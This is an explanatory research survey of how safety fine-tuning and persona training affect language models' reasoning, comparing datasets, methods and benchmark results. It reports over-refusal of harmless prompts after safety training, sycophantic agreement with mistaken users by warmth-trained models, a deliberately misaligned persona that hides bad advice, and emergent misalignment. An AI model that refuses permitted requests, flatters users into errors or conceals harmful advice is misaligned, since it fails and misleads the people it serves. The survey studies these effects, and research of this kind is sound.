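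Zhang and colleagues scored the RealSafe models' compliance with StrongREJECT's unmodified harmful requests from 0 to 1, and safety training reduced it to 0.00 at every model size. The table shows how reasoning accuracy changed, in points.

| Size | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | +0.1 | −5.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| 7B | +1.2 | −3.1 | +1.4 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
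| 8B | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| 14B | +1.0 | +4.8 | +0.7 | −1.8 | +1.2 |
| 32B | −0.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

The paper's own averages are more favourable because they include TruthfulQA, on which every model improved by 3 to 8 points. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, so it is a weak measure of multi-step reasoning. Without it, the averages of four of the five models fell slightly. LiveCodeBench scores fell at every size, by at most six problems out of 166. A small loss in programming ability is plausible, but none of these declines is close to the one DirectRefusal caused.

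Safety training can make a model much less useful even if the model keeps its mathematical ability. After training, the 7B model refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 8.4%, and even the 32B model refused 18.8%, up from 4.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training data lacked harmless examples.

The three studies differ in too many ways to identify one decisive factor. The two that found little loss used lower learning rates and fewer passes over the data, and both trained DeepSeek models on text from other DeepSeek models. The total amount of training does not explain the difference, because Jiang and colleagues trained on 16 times as many examples, counting repeats, as Huang and colleagues, yet found little loss. Preserving mathematical ability does not require harmless prompts in the training data, since RealSafe had none.

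### Stage-by-stage results from developers

Developers' reports show what happens in a full training sequence. Qwen3-32B's developers first trained it on reasoning with reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned it to give quick answers without a chain of thought when asked, mixing in examples of reasoning that the model had written itself to protect its reasoning ability. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, satisfying preferences and using tools. The scores are for the model with its chain of thought turned on.

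| After | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 83.8 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning for quick answers | 81.9 | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| General reinforcement learning | 81.4 | 65.7 | 68.4 |

The developers averaged 64 responses to each AIME problem, so the overall fall of 2.4 points has a standard error from random sampling of at most about 1.2. The model probably got slightly worse on these 30 problems, although another year's problems might show a different change. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* conjectures that training on a broader range of tasks caused the decline on hard tasks. The developers accepted the loss for the sake of versatility. Over the same two stages, the model's score on a test of instruction following rose from 73.0 to 85.0.

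Results from 2026 show no consistent loss of reasoning ability. *Rufus-Air*, from Amazon, describes a model that went through six more stages after reasoning training, ending with reinforcement learning on preferences. Over those stages, its score went from 88.0 to 88.3 on AIME 2025, from 87.4 to 86.7 on AIME 2026 and from 73.5 to 75.6 on GPQA. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 75.9 after the coding stage to 76.4 at the end. The team did not run these tests after every stage, so they could have missed a temporary loss.

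*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its model's score on AIME 2026 rose from 53 after supervised fine-tuning to 70 after a further stage called APO. This model had much more room to improve than Qwen3-32B had after its reasoning training, and APO may have taught it to reason better as well as to match preferences.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a narrow final stage that trained the models to follow a charter. This stage raised the charter score by 9.9 points and changed most other test scores by no more than a few points. But over the alignment stages as a whole, the models came to refuse far more harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, as the RealSafe models did.

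None of these reports isolates the effect of safety training, and most of the stages also taught useful skills. But they do show that post-training can follow the reasoning stage without a large loss of reasoning ability. The 31-point drop came from narrow training that made five passes over 1,000 refusals and included no reasoning tasks.

### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that learning to refuse changes weights that reasoning needs, however the refusal is worded. A safety step that raises the reasoning loss generally involves conflicting gradients whatever the cause, but this explanation attributes the conflict to refusal itself. If this explanation is right, removing the conflicting part of each gradient should protect reasoning even with the same training data.

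Another explanation is that the training text differs from what the model would write itself. When the model gives a training token probability p, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. The gradient's magnitude is therefore 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Text full of improbable tokens changes the model more, and some of that change affects how it writes about mathematics. Adam rescales gradients, so the actual steps may differ less than these magnitudes do. If this explanation is right, refusals in the model's own words should do little damage.

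The remaining explanation is that the model imitates the length of the reasoning in its training data. Every DirectRefusal example has one short sentence in place of a chain of thought, so after five epochs the model may have learned to think briefly about everything, including competition problems. If so, its solutions should become shorter, and making it reason at length should restore most of its accuracy.

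The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results in some experiments:

| Experiment | Refusal conflicts with reasoning | Unfamiliar text | Imitation of short thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the model's own words, with one line of thinking | loss remains | loss shrinks | loss remains |
| Refusals with long thinking by a different kind of model | loss remains | loss remains | loss shrinks |
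| Short, unfamiliar answers to harmless questions | little loss | loss | loss |
| Making the damaged model reason at length | little recovery | little recovery | large recovery |

In the first experiment, Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rephrase the DirectRefusal examples and then trained it on the result. One rewritten thought, "For safety, I must not answer this question", is as short as the original. Mean reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before training, 48.7% after training on the rephrased examples, and 18.5% after training on the original wording. The mean safety score was 96.3% with the rephrased examples and 99.5% with the originals. This is good evidence that the wording matters, but it does not rule out imitation, because rephrasing also replaced one fixed sentence with varied ones, and a model may pick up an identical sentence more readily.

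The same team found that accuracy fell as they trained on more original examples, from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. In a separate experiment with 600 examples, raising the share of rewritten examples from none to all increased accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and 29.0% results both appear to come from training on 600 original examples, so accuracy may vary by more than 10 points between runs. The team also reports that models with less accurate reasoning wrote solutions less like the original model's. This is limited support, because a model that has stopped reasoning for any cause will write different solutions.

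Training on long reasoning does not prevent the loss. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons for several paragraphs about safety policies. Accuracy fell to 40.7%, which is 17 points below the original but much higher than with DirectRefusal, as the imitation account predicts. Rephrasing STAR-1 in the model's own words raised accuracy only to 44.1%, so unfamiliar wording explains little of that loss.

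The comparison in *SafeChain* is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues trained their models on the same 40,000 prompts with responses from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that does not write long chains of thought. The 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, whereas training on the DeepSeek responses left it unchanged. The GPT-3.5 responses were unfamiliar to the model and lacked long reasoning, so either property could explain the drop. The two versions also did not learn to refuse to the same degree: 95.2% of responses on StrongREJECT were safe after training on GPT-3.5 responses, compared with 53.4% after training on DeepSeek responses.

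Huang and colleagues suggested that SafeChain barely affected DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B because a related model had written it, making it familiar. But the three models they compared had also learned to reason from different data, and some may have had reasoning that was harder to disrupt. Sheikh's experiments showed that this can matter a lot, since two versions of a model with equal accuracy responded very differently to the same twenty updates.

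The idea that refusing inherently damages reasoning has the least support. The 7B RealSafe model refused 98% of XSTest's unsafe prompts and most of the harmless ones, yet it solved 94.9% of MATH-500, slightly more than before safety training. Shi and colleagues found that training on short factual answers, with no refusals, also damaged their models' mathematics, so the damage can occur without refusals. But none of these safety studies measured the gradients, so a smaller conflict between refusing and reasoning remains possible.

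Unfamiliar wording is therefore the best-supported cause of the DirectRefusal loss, and imitation of its short thinking probably adds to it. This is why later work such as *ThinkSafe* (2026) has each model write its own safety examples. The fourth experiment in the table would measure how much imitation contributes by holding the damaged model's reasoning block open, as Sheikh did, and counting how many of the lost problems it can solve. This needs no further training.

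## What persona training does to reasoning

A model can give more wrong answers after persona training for three reasons. It may be worse at reasoning through problems. It may get more facts wrong, even on questions that need no reasoning. Or it may agree with users who are mistaken, which researchers call sycophancy. These problems need different tests: mathematics or programming for reasoning, plain factual questions for accuracy, and the same factual questions with a wrong suggestion added for sycophancy. The largest study of persona training described here found more factual errors and more sycophancy, but no drop in mathematics scores.

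### Warm models and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 responses in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten responses. They trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which changes all the weights, and the other models using low-rank adaptation with a rank of 8. They tested each model after two epochs because warmth hardly increased after that.

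The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm models did worse on all four tests.

| Test | Content | Increase in error rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 4.9 |

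A regression over all the models and tests found an average increase of 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the reported averages reach only about 12 even under the worst conditions, so increases near 30 must come from particular models and types of message.

Sad messages were one of the worst conditions. When each question included an added sentence expressing sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. Anger and happiness made no clear difference to this gap, but it narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

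MedQA is the closest of the four to a reasoning test, since many of its questions ask for a diagnosis from symptoms and test results. Some of the 8.6-point increase could therefore come from lost reasoning ability, but the study does not separate this from lost recall.

### Agreement with mistaken users

To measure sycophancy, the team added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This made both versions of every model less accurate, but the warm versions' accuracy fell more. Their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

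Greater sycophancy accounts for only about 4 points of that 11-point gap. The warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher when the user suggested nothing, so stopping them from deferring to users would still leave most of the gap.

The two problems can also appear in the same response. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes an answer from a Mistral-Small model trained to be warm. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the model apologised for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were right and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, and the question as printed contains no suggestion for the model to agree with.

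The instructions for rewriting the responses may explain some of this. The team told GPT-4o to preserve every fact, but also to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance, like a "closest and most supportive friend". The models may have learned to be accommodating as well as friendly in tone. The team suggests adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, but did not test this.

### The cold control and the general tests

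Any fine-tuning might have raised the error rate, so the team also trained cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. For the training data, GPT-4o rewrote the responses in the same conversations to be direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions.

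This is good evidence that the warm content matters. The warm and cold versions both learned from text that GPT-4o had rewritten, so unfamiliar wording alone probably didn't cause the extra errors in the Qwen and Llama models. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because the team had to use a lower learning rate to keep its cold training stable. The warm models also wrote shorter responses, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

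The warm models solved about as many of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as the originals. Four of the five also kept their scores on MMLU, while Llama-8B lost 8.6 points. Fine-tuning for warmth therefore did not cause a broad loss of ability in the larger models.

But these results do not show that persona training preserves difficult reasoning. Many models already score near the maximum on GSM8K and MMLU, and none of the five models tested is a reasoning model. Both tests also required answers in a fixed form, which may give a persona less influence than the open conversation used in the factual tests. The team did not add sad messages or wrong beliefs to the mathematics problems. Doing so would show whether a warm model can still solve a problem when the user proposes a wrong solution.

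### Open Character Training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a full method for giving a model a persona. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, impulsive, mathematical, loving and deliberately misaligned ones.

The recipe starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One in the humorous constitution begins "I am not afraid to gently tease". The next stage is DPO. The preferred responses come from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The rejected responses come from the model being trained, which answers the same prompts without the constitution. The team added a KL penalty and a small SFT loss on the preferred responses, which helps keep them from becoming less probable during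 DPO.

In the last stage, the model generates 10,000 descriptions of its own character, such as a biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. The team then fine-tunes it on this text for one epoch, which makes the persona more persistent. When the original model had written the first response in a conversation, the fully trained Llama still replied in character more reliably than a version with only the DPO stage. A classifier that identified the persona scored 0.95 on the full version's replies and 0.79 on the DPO-only version's, where 1 is perfect.

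The team tested general ability for only three of the eleven personas. The "flourishing" persona puts humanity's wellbeing first, and the misaligned one hides bad advice in answers that look helpful. The table shows the change in each score, in points.

| Model | Persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | flourishing | −3.0 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
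| | loving | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| | misaligned | −11.8 | −3.8 | −4.1 | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | flourishing | −6.8 | +10.7 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| | loving | −7.3 | +10.5 | +0.1 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| | misaligned | −19.1 | +7.7 | −1.0 | −6.3 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | flourishing | +0.6 | +1.5 | +6.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| | loving | +2.7 | +3.4 | +5.3 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| | misaligned | −8.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −9.7 | −3.8 |

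Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses. Those losses may be learned behaviour, since that persona's constitution calls for subtly wrong answers and its training data contains them. But Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell by about 7 points with each of the two benign personas, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. This drop resembles the result for warm models. There was no such drop in Llama with the loving persona, or in Gemma with either benign persona, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

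The recipe is useful, but its effect on reasoning is unknown. The team scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, without letting them write anything first, so none of these tests measures a chain of thought. The tests also included no mathematics or programming problems. The team didn't test the impulsive persona, which they trained to jump to conclusions and which seems the most likely of the eleven to reason badly.

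### How much the trait matters

An older study suggests that training on some personalities damages reasoning much more than training on others. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the Big Five traits from psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers generated 100,000 short dialogues in which one speaker shows a high or low level of one trait, using a model trained on Facebook posts by people with known personality scores to guide the generation. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on each trait level, using either SFT or DPO. For DPO, the rejected response came from the opposite level of the same trait.

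The original model averaged 59.8% on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The table shows the same average for three of the traits.

| Trait level | Prompt only | SFT and prompt | DPO and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High neuroticism | 29.1 | 59.4 | 22.1 |
| Low neuroticism | 61.8 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| High conscientiousness | 53.2 | 64.7 | 61.6 |
| Low conscientiousness | 32.1 | 62.5 | 54.4 |
| High extraversion | 56.6 | 64.2 | 59.7 |
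| Low extraversion | 33.4 | 64.7 | 62.7 |

For openness and agreeableness, all the scores were between 51.8% and 65.0%.

The model's math score fell sharply to 22.1% after DPO for high neuroticism, but the training may have caused little of that fall. The test prompt also named the trait, and this prompt alone lowered the score to 29.1% without any training. The trained model may still have been able to solve the problems but answered as an anxious person who gets sums wrong. Testing it without the prompt would help show whether it kept this ability, and anyone training a persona should test the model both with and without the prompt.

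SFT looks much safer in these results. Even with the prompt, the lowest mathematics score after SFT was 58.7%, and the fine-tuned model scored above the original at seven of the ten trait levels. Everyday dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model mathematics. GSM8K counts only exact matches, so some of the gain may come from answers in a format that the scoring software could read.

Li and colleagues point out that their results partly match human psychology, in which conscientious people tend to reason better and neurotic people worse. This may only mean that the model imitates such people. The effect of a persona prompt also varies between models. Poonia and Jain (2025) found in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* that, in a model with 1 billion weights, personas such as a "bad student" lowered the probability of the correct MMLU answer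 by only about 0.3 points compared with positive personas.

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, looked for links between personality and ability without training for any particular trait. They continued the pretraining of one base model, Llama-3-8B, on eleven mixtures of text, such as legal documents or programming forums, of about 69 million tokens each. They then gave each version a personality questionnaire and compared the results with its scores on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. They report that extraversion correlated with higher MMLU-Pro scores, at 0.43 for science and mathematics and 0.48 for social science.

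These correlations are weak evidence. With only 12 models, counting the original, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. The original model also had both the highest extraversion score and the highest accuracy in these subjects. Among the retrained versions alone, the correlations recalculated from the published scores drop to −0.06 and 0.11, so the pattern comes from comparing the original with those versions.

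The study does show clear forgetting. All eleven versions scored 2.8 to 7.3 points lower than the original on the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. Even the version trained on scientific papers and mathematics lost 6.7 points. A developer who builds a persona by continuing pretraining on text in the right style should expect some loss of this kind, whatever the personality.

### Training on verifiable answers weakens personas

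Training a model to reason can also affect its ability to play a character. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PerMix-RLVR*, focusing on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They first compared released models by asking each to solve mathematics problems as a kindergartener. A judge model found Llama-3.1-8B more childlike than Qwen3-32B in 50.2% of comparisons and less childlike in 33.0%. Qwen3-32B had undergone this kind of reinforcement learning and Llama had not, but the two models differ in many other ways.

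The paper's explanation is that the reward favours any style in which the model tends to get the right answer. Suppose the model can write in several styles, and μ is its chance of solving a given problem in one of them. After training with a KL penalty of strength β, the share of responses in that style is proportional to

original share × [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) μ].

If a model initially writes half its responses in a formal style and half in a childlike one, and solves the problem 80% of the time in the formal style and 20% in the childlike one, then training with β = 0.5 raises the formal style's share to 73%. The childlike style becomes less common even though the reward doesn't depend on style. The derivation assumes that style can be separated from reasoning, which the authors acknowledge is a simplification.

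In a controlled experiment, they also trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's training problems in different ways. Each accuracy below is averaged over 16 personas named in the prompt, and the last column is a score for how consistently the model stayed in character on a separate test.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (easy) | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 42.5 | 25.4 | 3.19 |
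| SFT on plain solutions | 75.8 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 2.53 |
| SFT on plain solutions, with persona prompts | 75.2 | 34.2 | 25.0 | 2.88 |
| SFT on solutions in the persona's style, with persona prompts | 78.7 | 37.4 | 21.2 | 3.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 86.1 | 46.8 | 26.4 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning with persona prompts | 86.4 | 47.1 | 26.4 | 3.41 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved accuracy in mathematics but slightly reduced persona consistency, from 3.19 to 3.06. The paper's remedy, PerMix-RLVR, adds a randomly chosen persona to the prompt of every training problem and leaves the reward unchanged. It gave the highest persona consistency and kept the gains in mathematics. Under the persona that lowered accuracy most, the MATH-500 score rose from 28.6% to 41.0% with PerMix-RLVR, compared with 34.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The drop in persona consistency is small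 and comes from one model, so there is stronger evidence that PerMix-RLVR helps than that ordinary reinforcement learning weakens personas.

### Direct tests of mathematics and code

The same table contains one of the few direct tests of mathematics and code before and after training on persona-styled text. SFT on solutions that another model had rewritten in a persona's style lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on GSM8K, 5.1 on MATH-500 and 4.2 on the easy programming problems. SFT on plain solutions lowered the two mathematics scores more, by 7.7 and 7.9 points, so the persona's style does not seem to have caused the loss in mathematics. It may have reduced programming accuracy, since the persona-styled version scored 3.8 points below the version trained on plain solutions with the same kind of prompts.

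Without the plain version for comparison, the persona would probably have seemed responsible for the whole loss. Persona experiments need a control trained on the same prompts with responses in a neutral style, like this plain version or the cold models in the warmth study.

Direct evidence is scarce. Of the studies described here, only three report mathematics scores before and after persona training, and only *PerMix-RLVR* reports coding scores. The warmth study used a single, easy mathematics test, and *BIG5-CHAT* did not separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. *PerMix-RLVR* trained on mathematics solutions, whereas most developers would use conversations.

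None of these papers trained a reasoning model, whose reasoning may suffer more from persona training. Conversational data usually consists of short replies without a chain of thought, so a warm persona that doesn't lower an ordinary assistant's GSM8K score could still make a reasoning model end its reasoning too early on competition problems. One could test this by training two copies of a reasoning model, one on warm and one on neutral versions of the same conversations, then comparing the accuracy and length of their solutions on OlympiadBench, with and without the persona in the prompt.

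## Choosing the training data and the objective

Unfamiliar wording is the best-supported cause of the large losses from safety training. The first decision is therefore who writes the training responses.

### Why a model's own text disturbs it less

Suppose someone samples a model's answers to a set of prompts and fine-tunes the model on all of them. On average, this changes nothing. The expected gradient of the loss is

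−Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = −∇ Σ π(y|x) = 0,

where the sums run over all possible responses y, because the probabilities always add up to one. Each answer moves the weights in its own direction, and the movements cancel. If the trainer discards the unsafe answers, the movements no longer cancel and the model shifts towards safe answers. Text by another author also shifts the model towards that author's vocabulary and layout, which safety does not require.

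*ThinkSafe* makes this precise. Let α be the probability that the original model π₀ gives a response that passes a safety filter, and let π₀⁺ be the model's own distribution with the failing responses removed. For any distribution r that always passes the filter,

KL(r‖π₀) = log(1/α) + KL(r‖π₀⁺).

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if r is the model's own filtered distribution. For example, suppose a model complies with a harmful request 75% of the time, gives refusal A 20% of the time and gives refusal B 5% of the time. Keeping only its refusals gives 80% A and 20% B, at a distance of log 4 (about 1.39) from the original model. A teacher that always writes B is equally safe, but its distance is log 20 (about 3.00).

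This reasoning assumes an endless supply of fresh samples. With a small set and many passes, a model can still overfit to its own text, as it did in Sheikh's experiment.

Work outside safety training also supports using the model's own text. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, found that training on responses generated by a language model harmed performance on other tasks less than training on the usual data. In *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, training on the model's own correct answers halved the average drop in scores on other tests, to 2.5 points.

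### ThinkSafe

Filtering alone rarely yields enough useful refusals, because the prompts that pass are mostly ones that need no training. Jiang and colleagues kept a prompt only if five sampled answers were all safe, which happens with probability α⁵ if each answer is safe with probability α. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time passes this filter 59% of the time, while one it answers safely 25% of the time passes about once in a thousand tries.

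*ThinkSafe* avoids this by placing an instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The model then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless prompts without any instruction. A separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, removes unsafe responses, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest with the instruction deleted. The instruction changes which refusals the model tends to write, so the training text is not quite as close as possible to the model's normal output, but it stays familiar. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures this familiarity, with lower values meaning more predictable text. For Qwen3-1.7B, the ThinkSafe data had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.14.

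The team used the SafeChain prompts and trained for three epochs. In the table, the reasoning score is the mean accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, with eight responses per question. The failure rate averages the share of harmful responses on three tests and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
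|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 43.97 | 48.22 | 29.65 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 64.39 | 35.27 | 17.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 77.18 | 22.58 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 78.42 | 19.57 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 53.77 | 57.30 | 50.24 | 42.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 69.18 | 69.61 | 43.73 | 29.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 67.68 | 67.57 | 39.11 | 19.09 |

No model lost more than a point, but the gains are less convincing. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's improvement comes from GPQA, where its score rose from 50.7% to 59.7%. Its average on the other three tests rose by only 0.1 points. All five competing methods, even DirectRefusal, also raised the GPQA score to between 57% and 62%, so the original model's score was probably too low for some reason unrelated to reasoning.

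The competing datasets also did little harm. Every run used low-rank adaptation, and no method lowered accuracy by more than about 5 points, whereas DirectRefusal lowered it by 31 and 39 points when other teams trained all the weights. ThinkSafe's advantage is clearest on the 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, which scored between 62.9% and 66.4% after training with the competing methods.

A swap between two models of similar size gives stronger evidence. The team had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model each write ThinkSafe data, then trained each on the other's. Qwen3's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points, to about 42%. Qwen3 may partly have copied the mistakes of the DeepSeek model, which is a weaker reasoner, but it scored well below that model's own 54%.

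The team also deleted the reasoning from the refusals but kept the rest in the model's own words. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then fell to 64.1%, and its failure rate rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. So using the model's own words doesn't prevent all of the loss if the examples contain no reasoning, which fits the idea that models imitate the length of the reasoning they train on.

ThinkSafe relies on the original model to recognise a harmful request when told to look for one. A base model without safety training may not be able to do this. Errors in the classifier also pass straight into the training data.

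For a persona, the equivalent would be to have the original model reason through and answer ordinary questions under a persona instruction, then train it on that reasoning and those answers with the instruction removed. The *ThinkSafe* experiments cover only safety.

### Rewriting an existing dataset

Distribution-grounded refinement, from Xie and colleagues, suits a trainer who already has a safety dataset. The trainer asks the model that will be fine-tuned to express each example's reasoning "in your own words", and then to do the same with the final answer. The original text stays in the dataset if the rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens without finishing, or if it contains phrases that show the model commenting on the rewriting task instead of doing it.

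As with DirectRefusal, rewriting R1-ACT brought a large improvement. R1-ACT's responses follow a fixed sequence of understanding the request, judging its harmfulness and deciding what to do. After training on this dataset, s1.1-7B's reasoning accuracy was 21.1% with the original wording and 42.3% with the rewritten version. In both cases, 98.4% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal raised accuracy after training from 47.0% to 60.1%, but the share of safe responses fell from 97.0% to 93.9%.

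None of these runs restored the model's original accuracy. Rewriting worked much better with low-rank adaptation. The smaller model reached 59.2% accuracy, slightly above its original 57.8%, and 98.7% of its responses were safe. The matching run with the original wording isn't a valid comparison, because its safety scores were identical to the untrained model's on all three tests, which suggests training had no effect.

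A smaller dataset might also help. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%. But the models also refused many harmless prompts. After fine-tuning on the ten STAR-1 examples, the model answered only 30.2% of XSTest. Xie and colleagues did not test reasoning in these runs.

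### TESSY

Sometimes the model cannot write good examples itself. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to use solutions from a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to improve Qwen3-8B's programming. In their method, TESSY, Qwen3-8B writes the connecting phrases in each example, such as "Okay, let's see", and GPT-OSS-120B writes the parts that solve the problem.

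The student first generates up to 20 tokens. A small classifier marks where the text stops being mere connecting language, the software deletes everything after that point, and the teacher continues from there. Another classifier cuts off the teacher's text where it turns into connecting language, and the student takes over again. This repeats until the reasoning is complete, and then the student writes the final answer. The teacher labeled 100,000 passages from each model to train the classifiers.

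They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for up to nine epochs on 80,000 programming examples made in different ways.

| Training responses | LiveCodeBench Pro | OJBench (programming) | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.4 | 18.8 | 69.2 | 60.2 |
| Teacher only | 22.1 | 8.7 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 19.3 | 14.2 | 62.3 | 60.6 |
| Student, best of five answers | 26.1 | 18.3 | 66.8 | 60.6 |
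| TESSY | 36.7 | 25.4 | 70.1 | 59.3 |

TESSY was the only method that clearly improved programming, and it did so without a clear loss elsewhere. The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens in TESSY's data, so a minority of familiar text was enough to change the result. The tests' 40,000-token limit on responses may explain part of the teacher-only loss. GPT-OSS-120B needed more than that for many OJBench problems, so a student that had learned to reason at the same length could have reached the limit before finishing.

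Solutions that the student wrote after seeing the teacher's answer worked poorly as training data, even though they were in the student's own words. With the answer in view, the student could skip the hard steps, and reasoning that skips them is a poor example for problems where no answer is given. Familiar wording therefore doesn't make up for bad reasoning.

TESSY concerns programming, but it could also be used for safety training, with the teacher supplying the judgement about a request and the student supplying the phrasing. It suits persona training less well, because a persona consists largely of the style that TESSY leaves unchanged.

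### Replay

Replay protects reasoning more directly by including reasoning problems in the alignment data. The loss becomes

L = L_new + λ L_replay,

where λ sets the weight of the old skill. InstructGPT used pretraining text for this, and Qwen3's developers used reasoning examples the model had written itself. The model's own correct solutions are the natural choice, given the evidence above. Sheikh's result also suggests using many problems once each rather than a few problems repeatedly.

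Sun and colleagues tested replay within SAVeR², a reinforcement-learning method for safety. When the training mixture included mathematics, programming and general problems, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on MATH-500 and 33.7% on LiveCodeBench. Without those problems, it scored 90.6% and 30.1%. The differences amount to about twelve mathematics problems and six programming problems, so replay probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

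Too much replay dilutes the new behaviour. If four in five examples are replay in a run of fixed length, the new behaviour gets only a fifth of the training. A longer run can make up the difference but takes more compute, and it can't remove a real conflict between the two losses. Sun and colleagues saw a mild version of this trade-off when they added harmless prompts to the training data. Unnecessary refusals fell from 47.7% to 22.3%, but safe responses to harmful prompts also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

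*Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse problem, protecting alignment while teaching something else, and found a sharper trade-off. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice. Such training tends to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. To test whether training can have a narrow effect, they tried to confine the bad advice to medicine. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers did not preserve good behaviour elsewhere. Giving those examples more weight did, but the model then learned the medical behaviour less well.

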